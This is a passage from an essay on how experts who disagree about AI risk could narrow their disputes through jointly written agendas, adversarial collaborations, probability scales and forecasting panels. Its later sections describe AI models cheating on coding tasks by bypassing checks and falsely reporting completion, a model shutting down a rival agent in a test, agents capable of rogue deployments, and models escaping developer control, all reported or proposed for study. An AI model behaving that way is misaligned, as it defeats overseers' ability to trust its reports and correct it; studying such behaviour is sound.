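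An agenda can't narrow a disagreement if one side didn't help to write it. Neither edition of the Singapore Consensus lists Ng, LeCun, Narayanan or Kapoor as a contributor. Hinton isn't listed either, and the documents don't show whom the organisers invited, so these absences aren't evidence that they excluded anyone. Some contributors, such as Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, are best known for work on present-day harms. But the agenda is about how to make AI safer, and someone who thinks the main risks are exaggerated has little reason to spend two days improving it.

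Sending more invitations may not solve this. Dietterich declined the AI Impacts survey because of how it framed its questions, and a sceptic who receives a finished draft may also object to the framing. It would be better for sceptics to write half the questions before there is a draft. They might ask whether AI helps untrained people make biological weapons, or whether warnings from safety tests have predicted any harm outside the laboratory. The worried experts would then have to say what they would conclude from a reassuring answer.

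Organisers can also let people sign individual entries instead of the whole document, since a sceptic who rejects the agenda's framing may still accept some of its tests. They can print the names of those who refuse to sign, along with their reasons. Paying participants helps too, because people who think a danger is remote are unlikely to spend weeks studying it for free.

### Research as a reason to wait

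The most serious objection to a shared list is that it gives governments and companies an excuse to do nothing until the questions are answered. In 1954 American tobacco companies took out newspaper advertisements promising to fund research into smoking and health. They funded it for decades while insisting that whether smoking caused disease was still an open question. An AI company could support a list of technical questions to delay action in the same way.

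Acting early also has drawbacks. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. Governments can research a danger and regulate it at the same time, as they did with ozone, but a list of questions doesn't make them do both.

Some problems can be addressed without waiting for more research. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They consider the science of preventing AI-generated sexual abuse images comparatively mature, and see the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, limited adoption, and safeguards that people can easily remove. An agenda should list the measures that are ready to use, so that nobody can cite its open questions as a reason to postpone those measures.

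For questions that really are open, the specimen entry has a deadline and a rule that applies if no answer comes by then. Whoever benefits from that rule has a reason to stall. If the rule were that nothing changes, a developer could avoid new restrictions by refusing researchers access to its models. Because developers control that access, the specimen's rule puts them at a disadvantage if the answer is delayed. If the worried side also controlled something essential, such as the set of hidden flaws, the rule would have to put that side at a disadvantage for delay too. Otherwise, that side could keep the restriction in place by never finishing the test.

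Attaching policy to the questions may put some experts off. A sceptic might accept the test but oppose any new rule for developers, and Ng would have grounds to object if the agenda became a way to pass regulation without a debate. If so, the experts can sign everything except the last row and leave that to a government, as long as it fills the row in before the research starts.

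## Testing the questions jointly

Even when opponents have signed a question, the side that didn't run the test may not believe the result, sometimes with good reason. Mudrik (2025) cites a study of consciousness research which found that an experiment's methods alone were enough to predict which theory it would support. If AI research works the same way, a worried team and a sceptical team could both study a question carefully and both find what they expected. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents design one study together and agree beforehand on what each side predicts and which results would count against each side's view.

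### The procedure

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew up a protocol for such studies, and Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a revised version after trying it out. They called the method new, but had to correct this in an *Erratum* (2001) because Edwin Locke had already taken part in a similar exercise with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. A full version runs like this:

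1. Each side states the other's view until the other side accepts the summary. The 2001 protocol doesn't include this step, but participants in the 2023 study of AI-risk forecasts tried something similar on their video calls. It helps to expose disagreements that are only about words.
2. The two sides choose an arbiter whom both trust.
3. They agree on a design. If they dispute an earlier unpublished result, they repeat that experiment first.
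4. Each side registers its predictions, the results that would change its mind, and how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect. The arbiter keeps the record, so that nobody can later misremember what they predicted.
5. The arbiter or a neutral laboratory collects the data and controls them, working to deadlines that everyone has accepted.
6. Each side may propose one further experiment. Mellers and colleagues advise participants to assume that the first will be inconclusive, because people who dislike a result tend to notice flaws in the design that they had missed.
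7. Everyone publishes one article. If they still disagree, each side adds its own comments, at a length fixed in advance. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other.

### Disputes that narrowed

The 2001 collaboration examined a well-known error in judging probability. Students read about Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and has joined anti-nuclear protests. Some then estimated how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and others estimated how many are bank tellers and feminists. The second number can't be larger than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet in earlier studies, people asked the second question had given higher figures.

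Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda fitted a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig suspected that some students read "bank tellers and feminists" as bank tellers plus feminists, much as "friends and colleagues" can mean both groups together. He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists" to rule out that reading, and predicted that the error would vanish. Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data.

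| Average estimate, out of 100 | Experiment 1: one unrelated item as well | Experiment 2: nothing else to judge | Experiment 3: five unrelated items, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "Bank tellers and feminists" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "Bank tellers and are feminists" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment favoured Kahneman. Hertwig then used his extra experiment to remove the unrelated item, and the error disappeared with his wording, as he had predicted. Kahneman used his own extra experiment to add more unrelated items, and the error came back. Neither man had expected this pattern, and Kahneman wrote that the second result "came as a complete surprise to me".

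By the end, Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people can overcome the stereotype under some conditions. They agreed that comparing Linda's job with other items makes the error more likely, but disagreed about why. Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people. It found the error again for Linda, though not for a second character, and found no support for the ambiguity explanation. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, classes the outcome as mixed.

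Kahneman's later dispute with Matthew Killingsworth ended in agreement. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton had used more than 450,000 survey responses to argue that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well beyond $200,000. He had prompted 33,391 working Americans on their phones, typically three times a day, to report how they felt. With Mellers as facilitator, the two men reanalysed Killingsworth's data, and the three published the results in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023).

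They found that both patterns were real. Among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. Towards the happiest end, it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The levelling off and the faster rise roughly cancelled out, so Killingsworth's averages had shown a steady rise. Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person had smiled a lot the day before. Well-off people scored 89% of the maximum on the positive questions, so the questions could be used to identify unhappy people but not to distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy.

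This dispute was easier to settle than most. Before they started, each man accepted that the other's study was valid, and both agreed that Killingsworth's measure was the better one. They already had the data, and they admit they were lucky that the two studies matched so closely. Deaton didn't take part, and the paper notes that readers shouldn't assume he agrees.

Opponents can also share a mistake. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object that the data only compare richer people with poorer ones, so the data don't show what more money would do for a particular unhappy person, who might not stay among the unhappiest after a pay rise. The analysis also didn't adjust for other differences between rich and poor. Organisers of a joint test on AI should therefore send the design to someone outside both camps,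 who may question an assumption the opponents share.

### When both sides' predictions fail

The most ambitious adversarial collaboration so far tested two theories of consciousness. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory, including Stanislas Dehaene, say people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. They think the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this process. Supporters of integrated information theory, including Giulio Tononi, say consciousness is the way a network's parts influence one another as a single whole, and they locate it mainly at the back of the brain.

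Both sides helped to design the test and registered what would count as a pass or a failure. Neutral laboratories then showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects and letters for between half a second and a second and a half, and recorded their brain activity. They used scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull. The theories' supporters had no part in collecting or analysing the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported the results in *Nature*:

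| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Which areas hold information about the picture? | **Predicted:** the prefrontal cortex. **Found:** it held the category, such as face or object, but little or nothing about which way a face was turned. | **Predicted:** mainly the back of the brain, with nothing gained by adding prefrontal data. **Found:** as predicted. |
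| What happens while the picture is visible? | **Predicted:** a burst of prefrontal activity when it appears and another when it disappears. **Found:** only the first burst. | **Predicted:** activity at the back that lasts as long as the picture. **Found:** a pass, though only 25 of 657 electrodes showed it. |
| Which areas synchronise? | **Predicted:** the prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to the picture's category, briefly. **Found:** not on the registered measure, but some support on a second one. | **Predicted:** areas at the back, throughout. **Found:** only brief synchrony. |

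The missing second burst was the most serious failure for the workspace theory. Weak instruments are unlikely to explain it, because the same recording method detected such bursts in visual areas, and the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the pictures appeared. Integrated information theory's most serious failure was the lack of lasting synchrony, but this evidence is weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas.

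Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner, and neither side gave up its theory. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, a reply defending the workspace theory, counts several of the same analyses as confirmations, including the burst after a picture appears.

Meanwhile the public quarrel had grown. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Chalmers won the bet in 2023, based on early results from this test. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) reports that publicity for integrated information theory provoked an open letter from scientists and philosophers, who called the theory pseudoscience. About a hundred people, including Yoshua Bengio, signed a longer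 version, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). It argues that nobody could calculate the theory's central quantity for a human brain, even in principle, and that experiments like this one don't test the theory's core claims.

None of these critics was an author of the study, so they had never agreed that it was a fair test. Similarly, if LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed on an AI experiment, other experts could still dismiss it as irrelevant to the danger. Before collecting data, organisers can reduce this risk by publishing the design and inviting prominent outsiders to object to it.

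### Agreeing on numbers but not on their meaning

Political psychologists disagree about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, both are equally rigid, or people at the two extremes are the most rigid. Researchers from all three camps tested this together in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025). They first listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and dropped every one that any of them considered flawed. The only one left was how far people revise a belief after seeing evidence for it.

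In two studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political claims. For example, some saw the claim that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, while others saw the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants then read evidence for the claim from a source that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally, and rated the claim again. A moderator who had not led research for any of the camps analyzed the data.

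The differences were tiny. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who described themselves as one standard deviation more conservative (a typical amount of variation between people) revised their ratings by about one point less. The difference for extremism was 1.0 to 1.5 points.

All the researchers accepted these numbers, but they had not agreed beforehand how large a difference would matter. Those who expected conservatives to be more rigid could point out that the effect was in the direction they predicted in both studies, while those who expected no difference could point out that it was almost zero. Bowes and colleagues had deliberately set no cut-off because any precise one would have been arbitrary. That is true, but an arbitrary cut-off that both sides accept in advance is still better than one that each side chooses after seeing the data.

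Language models may be making some of the work of reaching such agreements easier. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used them to extract the two sides' claims, find the central disagreements and draft experiments. The dispute was about why people overestimate how many faces in a display belong to an ethnic minority. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments, and both camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged once they saw the results. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so the models may have contributed little to the convergence. In a dispute about AI risk, the two sides would also have to agree on which company's model to use.

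### Why a failed prediction rarely refutes a theory

Scientists can nearly always keep a theory after a failed prediction without making a mistake in logic. A theory predicts a result only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instruments work and that the participants followed the instructions:

(*T* and *A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₙ) → *O*

*T* is the theory, each *A* is an auxiliary assumption, and *O* is the predicted observation. If *O* doesn't happen, at least one item in the brackets is false, but logic alone doesn't show which. This is the Duhem–Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

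In the consciousness test, one auxiliary assumption was the location in the brain. Neither theory's mathematical or computational core mentions the prefrontal cortex, so Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that supporters could change the location and keep the core. Predictions about timing can change too. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion study in monkeys and mice. For this study, the workspace theory makes no strong prediction about what happens when a stimulus disappears. The theory's prediction about this was its clearest failure in people. The researchers may have settled the animal protocol before they knew the human results, so they didn't necessarily weaken the prediction because it had failed.

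Probability shows how much blame the theory should take. Suppose the prediction is certain to succeed if both the theory and a single auxiliary assumption are true, and that in every other case it is equally likely to fail. Suppose also that the theory and the assumption are independent. Then, after a failure:

P(*T* | failure) = P(*T*) × [1 − P(*A*)] ÷ [1 − P(*T*) × P(*A*)]

If a supporter is 90% sure of the theory but only 60% sure that the instruments could detect the effect, failing to find it would lower their confidence in the theory to 78%, because they would mostly blame the instruments. If they had been 95% sure of the instruments, the same failure would lower their confidence in the theory to 31%.

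The practical answer is to agree on the auxiliary assumptions beforehand and check them separately. In *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, the published plan for the consciousness test, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) sorted the possible outcomes into positive, negative, and negative but less conclusive because the methods might be at fault. This limits what people can blame on the methods after the results are in. It works less well for assumptions that belong to the theory, such as the location in the brain, unless supporters state in advance which of those they would give up.

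Nobody can list every assumption. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson of the consciousness test is about the measurements, not how vague or well defended the theories are. For AI, this is a reason to spend as much effort validating a test as running it.

### A joint test of an AI question

Opponents in the AI risk debate have hardly used this procedure, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 that they designed together are very hard to find. The 2023 study brought the two sides together but ran no experiments. In the dispute over the taxi model, two teams tested the same network, but each designed its own tests and published its own paper. One obstacle is that joint tests tend to produce small, qualified results, as Bowes and colleagues note, while scientists earn more credit for big ones.

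A good first joint test would check whether misbehaviour in a staged scenario predicts behaviour in ordinary use. Evaluators often put an AI model in an invented situation, such as working at a company that plans to replace it, and record whether it lies or sabotages its work. A sceptic may think the results reflect the situation more than the model, while a worried expert may think the situation brings out a tendency the model always has.

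The two sides first need a type of misbehaviour that is common enough to count in both settings. Attempts to seize power would be too rare. Cheating on programming tasks is a better choice. Here it means that a model disables or bypasses the checks on its code and then tells the user that the work is finished. With invented numbers, the test could run as follows:

1. A neutral institute gives each of 20 models 500 staged tasks that nobody can complete honestly, because the requirements contradict each other. An honest model reports the contradiction. The staged rate is the share of tasks on which the model cheats.
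2. The institute draws 5,000 real programming sessions for each model, from users who have consented. It includes only sessions in which the model's first attempt failed the user's checks, since a model that succeeds immediately has no reason to cheat. The ordinary rate is the share of these sessions in which it cheats.
3. The institute ranks the models by each rate and calculates the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.
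4. It also divides each model's ordinary rate by its staged rate and takes the median.

Both sides would register the following before the test:

| | Sceptic | Worried expert |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | Artificial situations produce artificial behaviour. | The staged tasks reveal a tendency that the model also has in ordinary work. |
| **Predicted rank correlation** | About 0.1 | About 0.7 |
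| **Predicted ratio of ordinary to staged rate** | Below 1 in 50 | Above 1 in 10 |
| **Correlation that would count against this side** | 0.5 or more | 0.3 or less |
| **What this side would then accept** | A model that does badly in staged tests is likelier than others to misbehave in use. | Staged tests of this kind don't show which models will misbehave in use. |

A correlation between 0.3 and 0.5 would be inconclusive. With 20 models, these thresholds separate the two predictions fairly well. The measured correlation will be at least 0.5 about nine times in ten if the true correlation is 0.7, but only about one time in 30 if it is 0.1.

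The ratio matters because each side could be partly right. If the correlation is 0.7 and the ratio is 1 in 100, staged tests identify the worst models but greatly exaggerate how often they misbehave. The sceptic would then have to accept that the tests are useful for comparing models, and the worried expert would have to stop quoting staged rates as if they described everyday use.

The two sides would also agree on the auxiliary assumptions and how to check them:

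| Assumption | How someone might use it to dismiss the result | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can't tell staged tasks from real ones. | "They hid their behaviour", or "they were playing along." | Each model sorts 200 mixed examples and gets no more than 60% right. | Leave that model out. |
| Reviewers recognise cheating in real sessions. | "They missed most of it." | The institute plants 200 known cases, and reviewers find at least 180. | Improve the review and repeat it. |
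| The models differ enough in the staged test. | "They were too similar for a correlation to appear." | The highest and lowest staged rates are at least 20 percentage points apart. | Add other models. |
| The real sessions are typical. | "The developers chose harmless ones." | The institute, not the developer, draws them at random. | Leave that developer's models out. |

The institute would complete these checks before calculating the correlation, and declare the test void if fewer than 15 models remained. This would prevent anyone from dismissing an unwelcome result by claiming afterwards that the models had recognised the test.

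Each side would still get one more experiment. The sceptic might replace the impossible tasks with difficult but possible ones, to see whether the models cheat only when they have no honest way to succeed. The worried expert might test whether the models behave differently when they have reason to think someone will inspect their code.

To apply the result on cheating in programming tasks to more dangerous behaviour, both sides must also assume that staged tests for sabotage or power-seeking are about as reliable as staged tests for cheating. The sceptic could accept every number in the study but reject that assumption, and so leave their forecast of catastrophe unchanged. Each side should therefore register how much each possible result would change its forecast, even if the change would be zero.

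## Reporting agreement and checking whether views have moved

After a joint test, policymakers will ask what the experts now agree on, and the organisers will want to know whether anyone's forecast of catastrophe has changed. A group can publish a statement that everyone accepts even if no one's forecast has changed.

### How climate scientists report agreement

The IPCC has the longest experience of writing such statements, and since 2010 its authors have used two scales. The first describes the state of the science. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into a level of confidence that runs from very low to very high. The second gives the probability of an outcome in words with fixed meanings:

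| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's 2021 assessment of climate sensitivity uses both scales. The IPCC judged it very likely that the value is between 2 and 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper end. The confidence ratings show that the evidence rules out low values more firmly than high ones, which the range alone would not show.

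Words for probability still mislead people even when they have official definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. The answers were much closer to 50% than the official definitions, and printing the numbers beside the words brought them closer to those definitions. Organisers of an AI assessment should also print the numbers beside the words.

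A worse failure came in 2007, when the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had recently sped up, but the IPCC had no agreed way to model this, so it left any future acceleration out of the range. It disclosed the omission in a column heading of its table, and added in the text that faster ice flow might raise the upper end by 10 to 20 centimetres and that nobody could yet give an upper bound. Many readers noticed only the 59. Because the highest figure in 2001 had been 88 centimetres, the danger seemed to have shrunk just as glaciologists were becoming more worried, even though the IPCC had calculated the two figures differently.

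Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had led it to leave out the possibilities that mattered most to anyone planning a sea wall. The IPCC later reported these possibilities better. In 2021 it gave a likely sea-level rise of about 60 centimetres to 1 metre by 2100 if emissions stay very high. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise of almost 2 metres.

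### How AI assessments do it

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, describes disagreement in words and has no scales of this kind. The first edition, published in January 2025, reported that experts broadly agreed that existing systems could not escape human control. Experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The second edition, published in February 2026, does the same. It describes futures in which AI progress stalls, continues as before or accelerates sharply up to 2030, and gives none of them a probability.

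This is more candid than leaving the dispute out, as the 2026 Singapore Consensus did in its section on loss of control. But "some experts" could mean 5% of them or half, and the reader doesn't learn what evidence would change any of their minds.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

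Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That rule favours things people can count, such as the United States' 75% share of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers. Ressa summarised the subject that divides experts most by saying that "control is not guaranteed." A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can accept that sentence as easily as someone who puts it at 20%. Requiring broad consensus can also repeat the mistake of 2007 by leaving out whatever the members can't agree on, which for AI includes the size of the catastrophic risk.

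Averaging the forecasts is no better. In the 2023 study, the two groups' final medians were 20% and 0.12%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds, which the Forecasting Research Institute uses to combine forecasts, gives 1.7%. The figure in an official summary could therefore differ about sixfold depending on a choice of method that few readers would notice, and neither figure describes what either group thinks. A more useful entry would give both medians, rate the evidence as limited and the agreement as low, and name the question whose answer the two sides expect to narrow the gap.

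### The same conclusion for different reasons

People can also agree on the level of risk but disagree about why. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as "low", up from "very low" in February. @IT's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026), a Japanese news report, attributes the change to the models' behaviour in deliberately extreme tests. In one test, several AI agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down one of its rivals.

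METR published a review of that part of the risk report on 20 October. Its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

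A headline reporting that both organisations call the risk low would be accurate, but it would leave out how long each judgement is likely to last. A judgement based on safeguards may still hold for a stronger model with the same safeguards, while one based on the model's weakness will no longer hold after the next big improvement.

Suppose two reviewers both put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, and both see a 50% chance that much more capable models will arrive within two years. The first trusts the safeguards and would stay at 2% either way. The second is reassured only by the current models' limited abilities, and would move to 3.8% if the stronger models arrive and 0.2% if they don't. The reviewers agree today, but they will end up 1.8 percentage points apart whether or not the stronger models arrive. The arrival of those models is therefore a divergent crux for them, though nobody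 could tell this from their current forecasts.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Finding the support inadequate is different from believing that the risk was high. A group reporting agreement could ask its members separately whether they believe a conclusion and whether the argument for it is adequate. It could also ask each member which one reason would change their mind if it turned out to be false.

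### The tournament of 2022

Checking whether views have moved requires forecasts from the same people at two different times. The largest attempt on this subject was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, exchanged arguments, and revised their forecasts, and they earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading others.

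After four months of discussion, the median forecasts of extinction from AI were roughly where they had begun, at 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory requires. They argue that it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will ever check the answer. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

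The second finding is hard to explain away. The first has an innocent explanation as well as a less innocent one, because someone who expects the danger to come from systems that don't yet exist should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. We can't tell which explanation is right until more time has passed.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, the ones that had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The probabilities below, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, show how likely each group had thought the actual result was.

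| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists gave each of these four results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, which counts in favour of the specialists' view of how fast AI improves. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65, but that overstates the evidence because the results were not independent. The same burst of progress lay behind all of them.

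Over all 38 questions, however, the specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and the differences between them could easily be chance. On green technology, for instance, the specialists did worse. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So specialists tended to expect faster change in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that existing trends would continue.

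The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, so a government can't yet settle the argument by listening to whoever has been right so far. This may change when the next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, though even then the record will cover only eight years of a 78-year forecast.

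A tournament is poorly suited to tracking how views change, because it ends. The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks several hundred specialists new questions every month and repeats some old ones. In the first waves, published in November 2025, the median specialist expected faster progress than the public did and slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies had predicted. Those waves were mostly about how fast AI would develop and spread. Regularly asking the same people, in the same words, for the probability of an existential catastrophe would show whether a given piece of news had changed their estimates.

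### Five questions from 2023

Some of the 2023 study's questions can already be answered, well before their 2030 deadline, so organisers can begin to compare the answers with what the participants expected. All the figures in this table are medians from Rosenberg and colleagues. The last two columns give the forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer is yes and then if it is no.

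| Question | Chance of yes: concerned, sceptics | Position in December 2026 | Concerned: yes, no | Sceptics: yes, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-free code | 65%, 70% | Yes in substance | 25%, 16% | 0.12%, 0.12% |
| Famous mathematics problem | 10%, 20% | Yes | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.10% |
| "Evidence of misalignment" | 40%, 1% | Not yet | 20%, 12% | 0.25%, 0.15% |
| Replication and avoiding shutdown | 25%, 1% | Not yet | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.10% |
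| Shutdown after power-seeking | 30%, 5% | Arguable | 30%, 18% | 0.20%, 0.12% |

The mathematics question, which has the clearest answer, was whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. An AI counted as responsible if people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, that he had developed with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations certified the 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof the next day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that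 he steered the project toward a promising approach and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy has to give the formal verdict, and it might have to consider one awkward point. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had privately shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, months earlier. If it holds up, someone could argue that the problem was already solved when Claude solved it. That objection would be legalistic, since the question was plainly about what AI can do.

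The coding question is harder to judge. It asked whether an AI would be able to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines". By September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a yes at 95%, according to a list beside a related question by LordNPython (2023), *When will a free and public AI be able to write*. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology program of about 16,000 lines without access to the original code or the internet, and hidden tests checked the result. But passing every test doesn't prove that a long program has no bugs, and programs of that length written by people nearly always have some. The person due to judge a similar question, Mantic's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, called "bug-free" silly and untestable and refused to apply it literally. A comparison with professional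 programmers' error rates would probably have given the 2023 participants a clearer answer.

The question labelled "Evidence of misalignment" has a different defect, which is that it tests for abilities rather than misalignment. It resolves yes only if METR determines that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". A perfectly obedient model could have all three abilities, and a model that lies to its evaluators would not count if it couldn't copy itself. So Anthropic can raise its rating of misalignment risk because of how its models behave, as it did in August, without bringing this question any closer to a yes. An organiser who relied on the label would miss that change.

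The question about replication and shutdown covers the same three abilities with fuller rules, and requires real conditions or tests that closely simulate them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, came closest to meeting that requirement. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary of the study, the main finding was that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very robust. A rogue deployment that people can easily end doesn't satisfy the third condition, and an agent inside a company isn't in the wild. On that reading the answer is still no, but much closer to yes than the sceptics' 1% implied.

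The fifth question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behaviour. Qualifying behaviour includes hacking on its own initiative and getting round its developers' attempts to curtail it. By August 2026, according to Buntz, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published reports of models that had escaped their control. Zvi reprints a list by the critic Nathan Calvin that mentions Claude hacking strangers, and a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, attributing those incidents to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. The question's condition has therefore probably been met. But the rule doesn't specify whether stopping one run and correcting a model's permissions counts as trying to "disable" the system, so a worried expert and a sceptic could each give the answer that suits them.

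Of the five, only the mathematics question has produced an answer that opponents would be likely to accept.

### Did forecasts of catastrophe move as predicted?

If the participants correctly predicted how they would respond, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should have barely changed their views. The sceptics' median would now be 0.12% instead of 0.10%. The concerned group's median would be slightly lower after a yes than after a no, a gap small enough that it could come from comparing medians across different people.

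Others reacted far more strongly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, wrote that this result was the one that people had "named, in advance, as the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI." Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes him but also gives the opposite reading, that the ability to prove theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Neither side had written down beforehand how much a proof should change anyone's estimate of the risk, so both readings can persist. The 22 participants had written it down, so they are worth asking again, but the institute does not seem to have done so yet.

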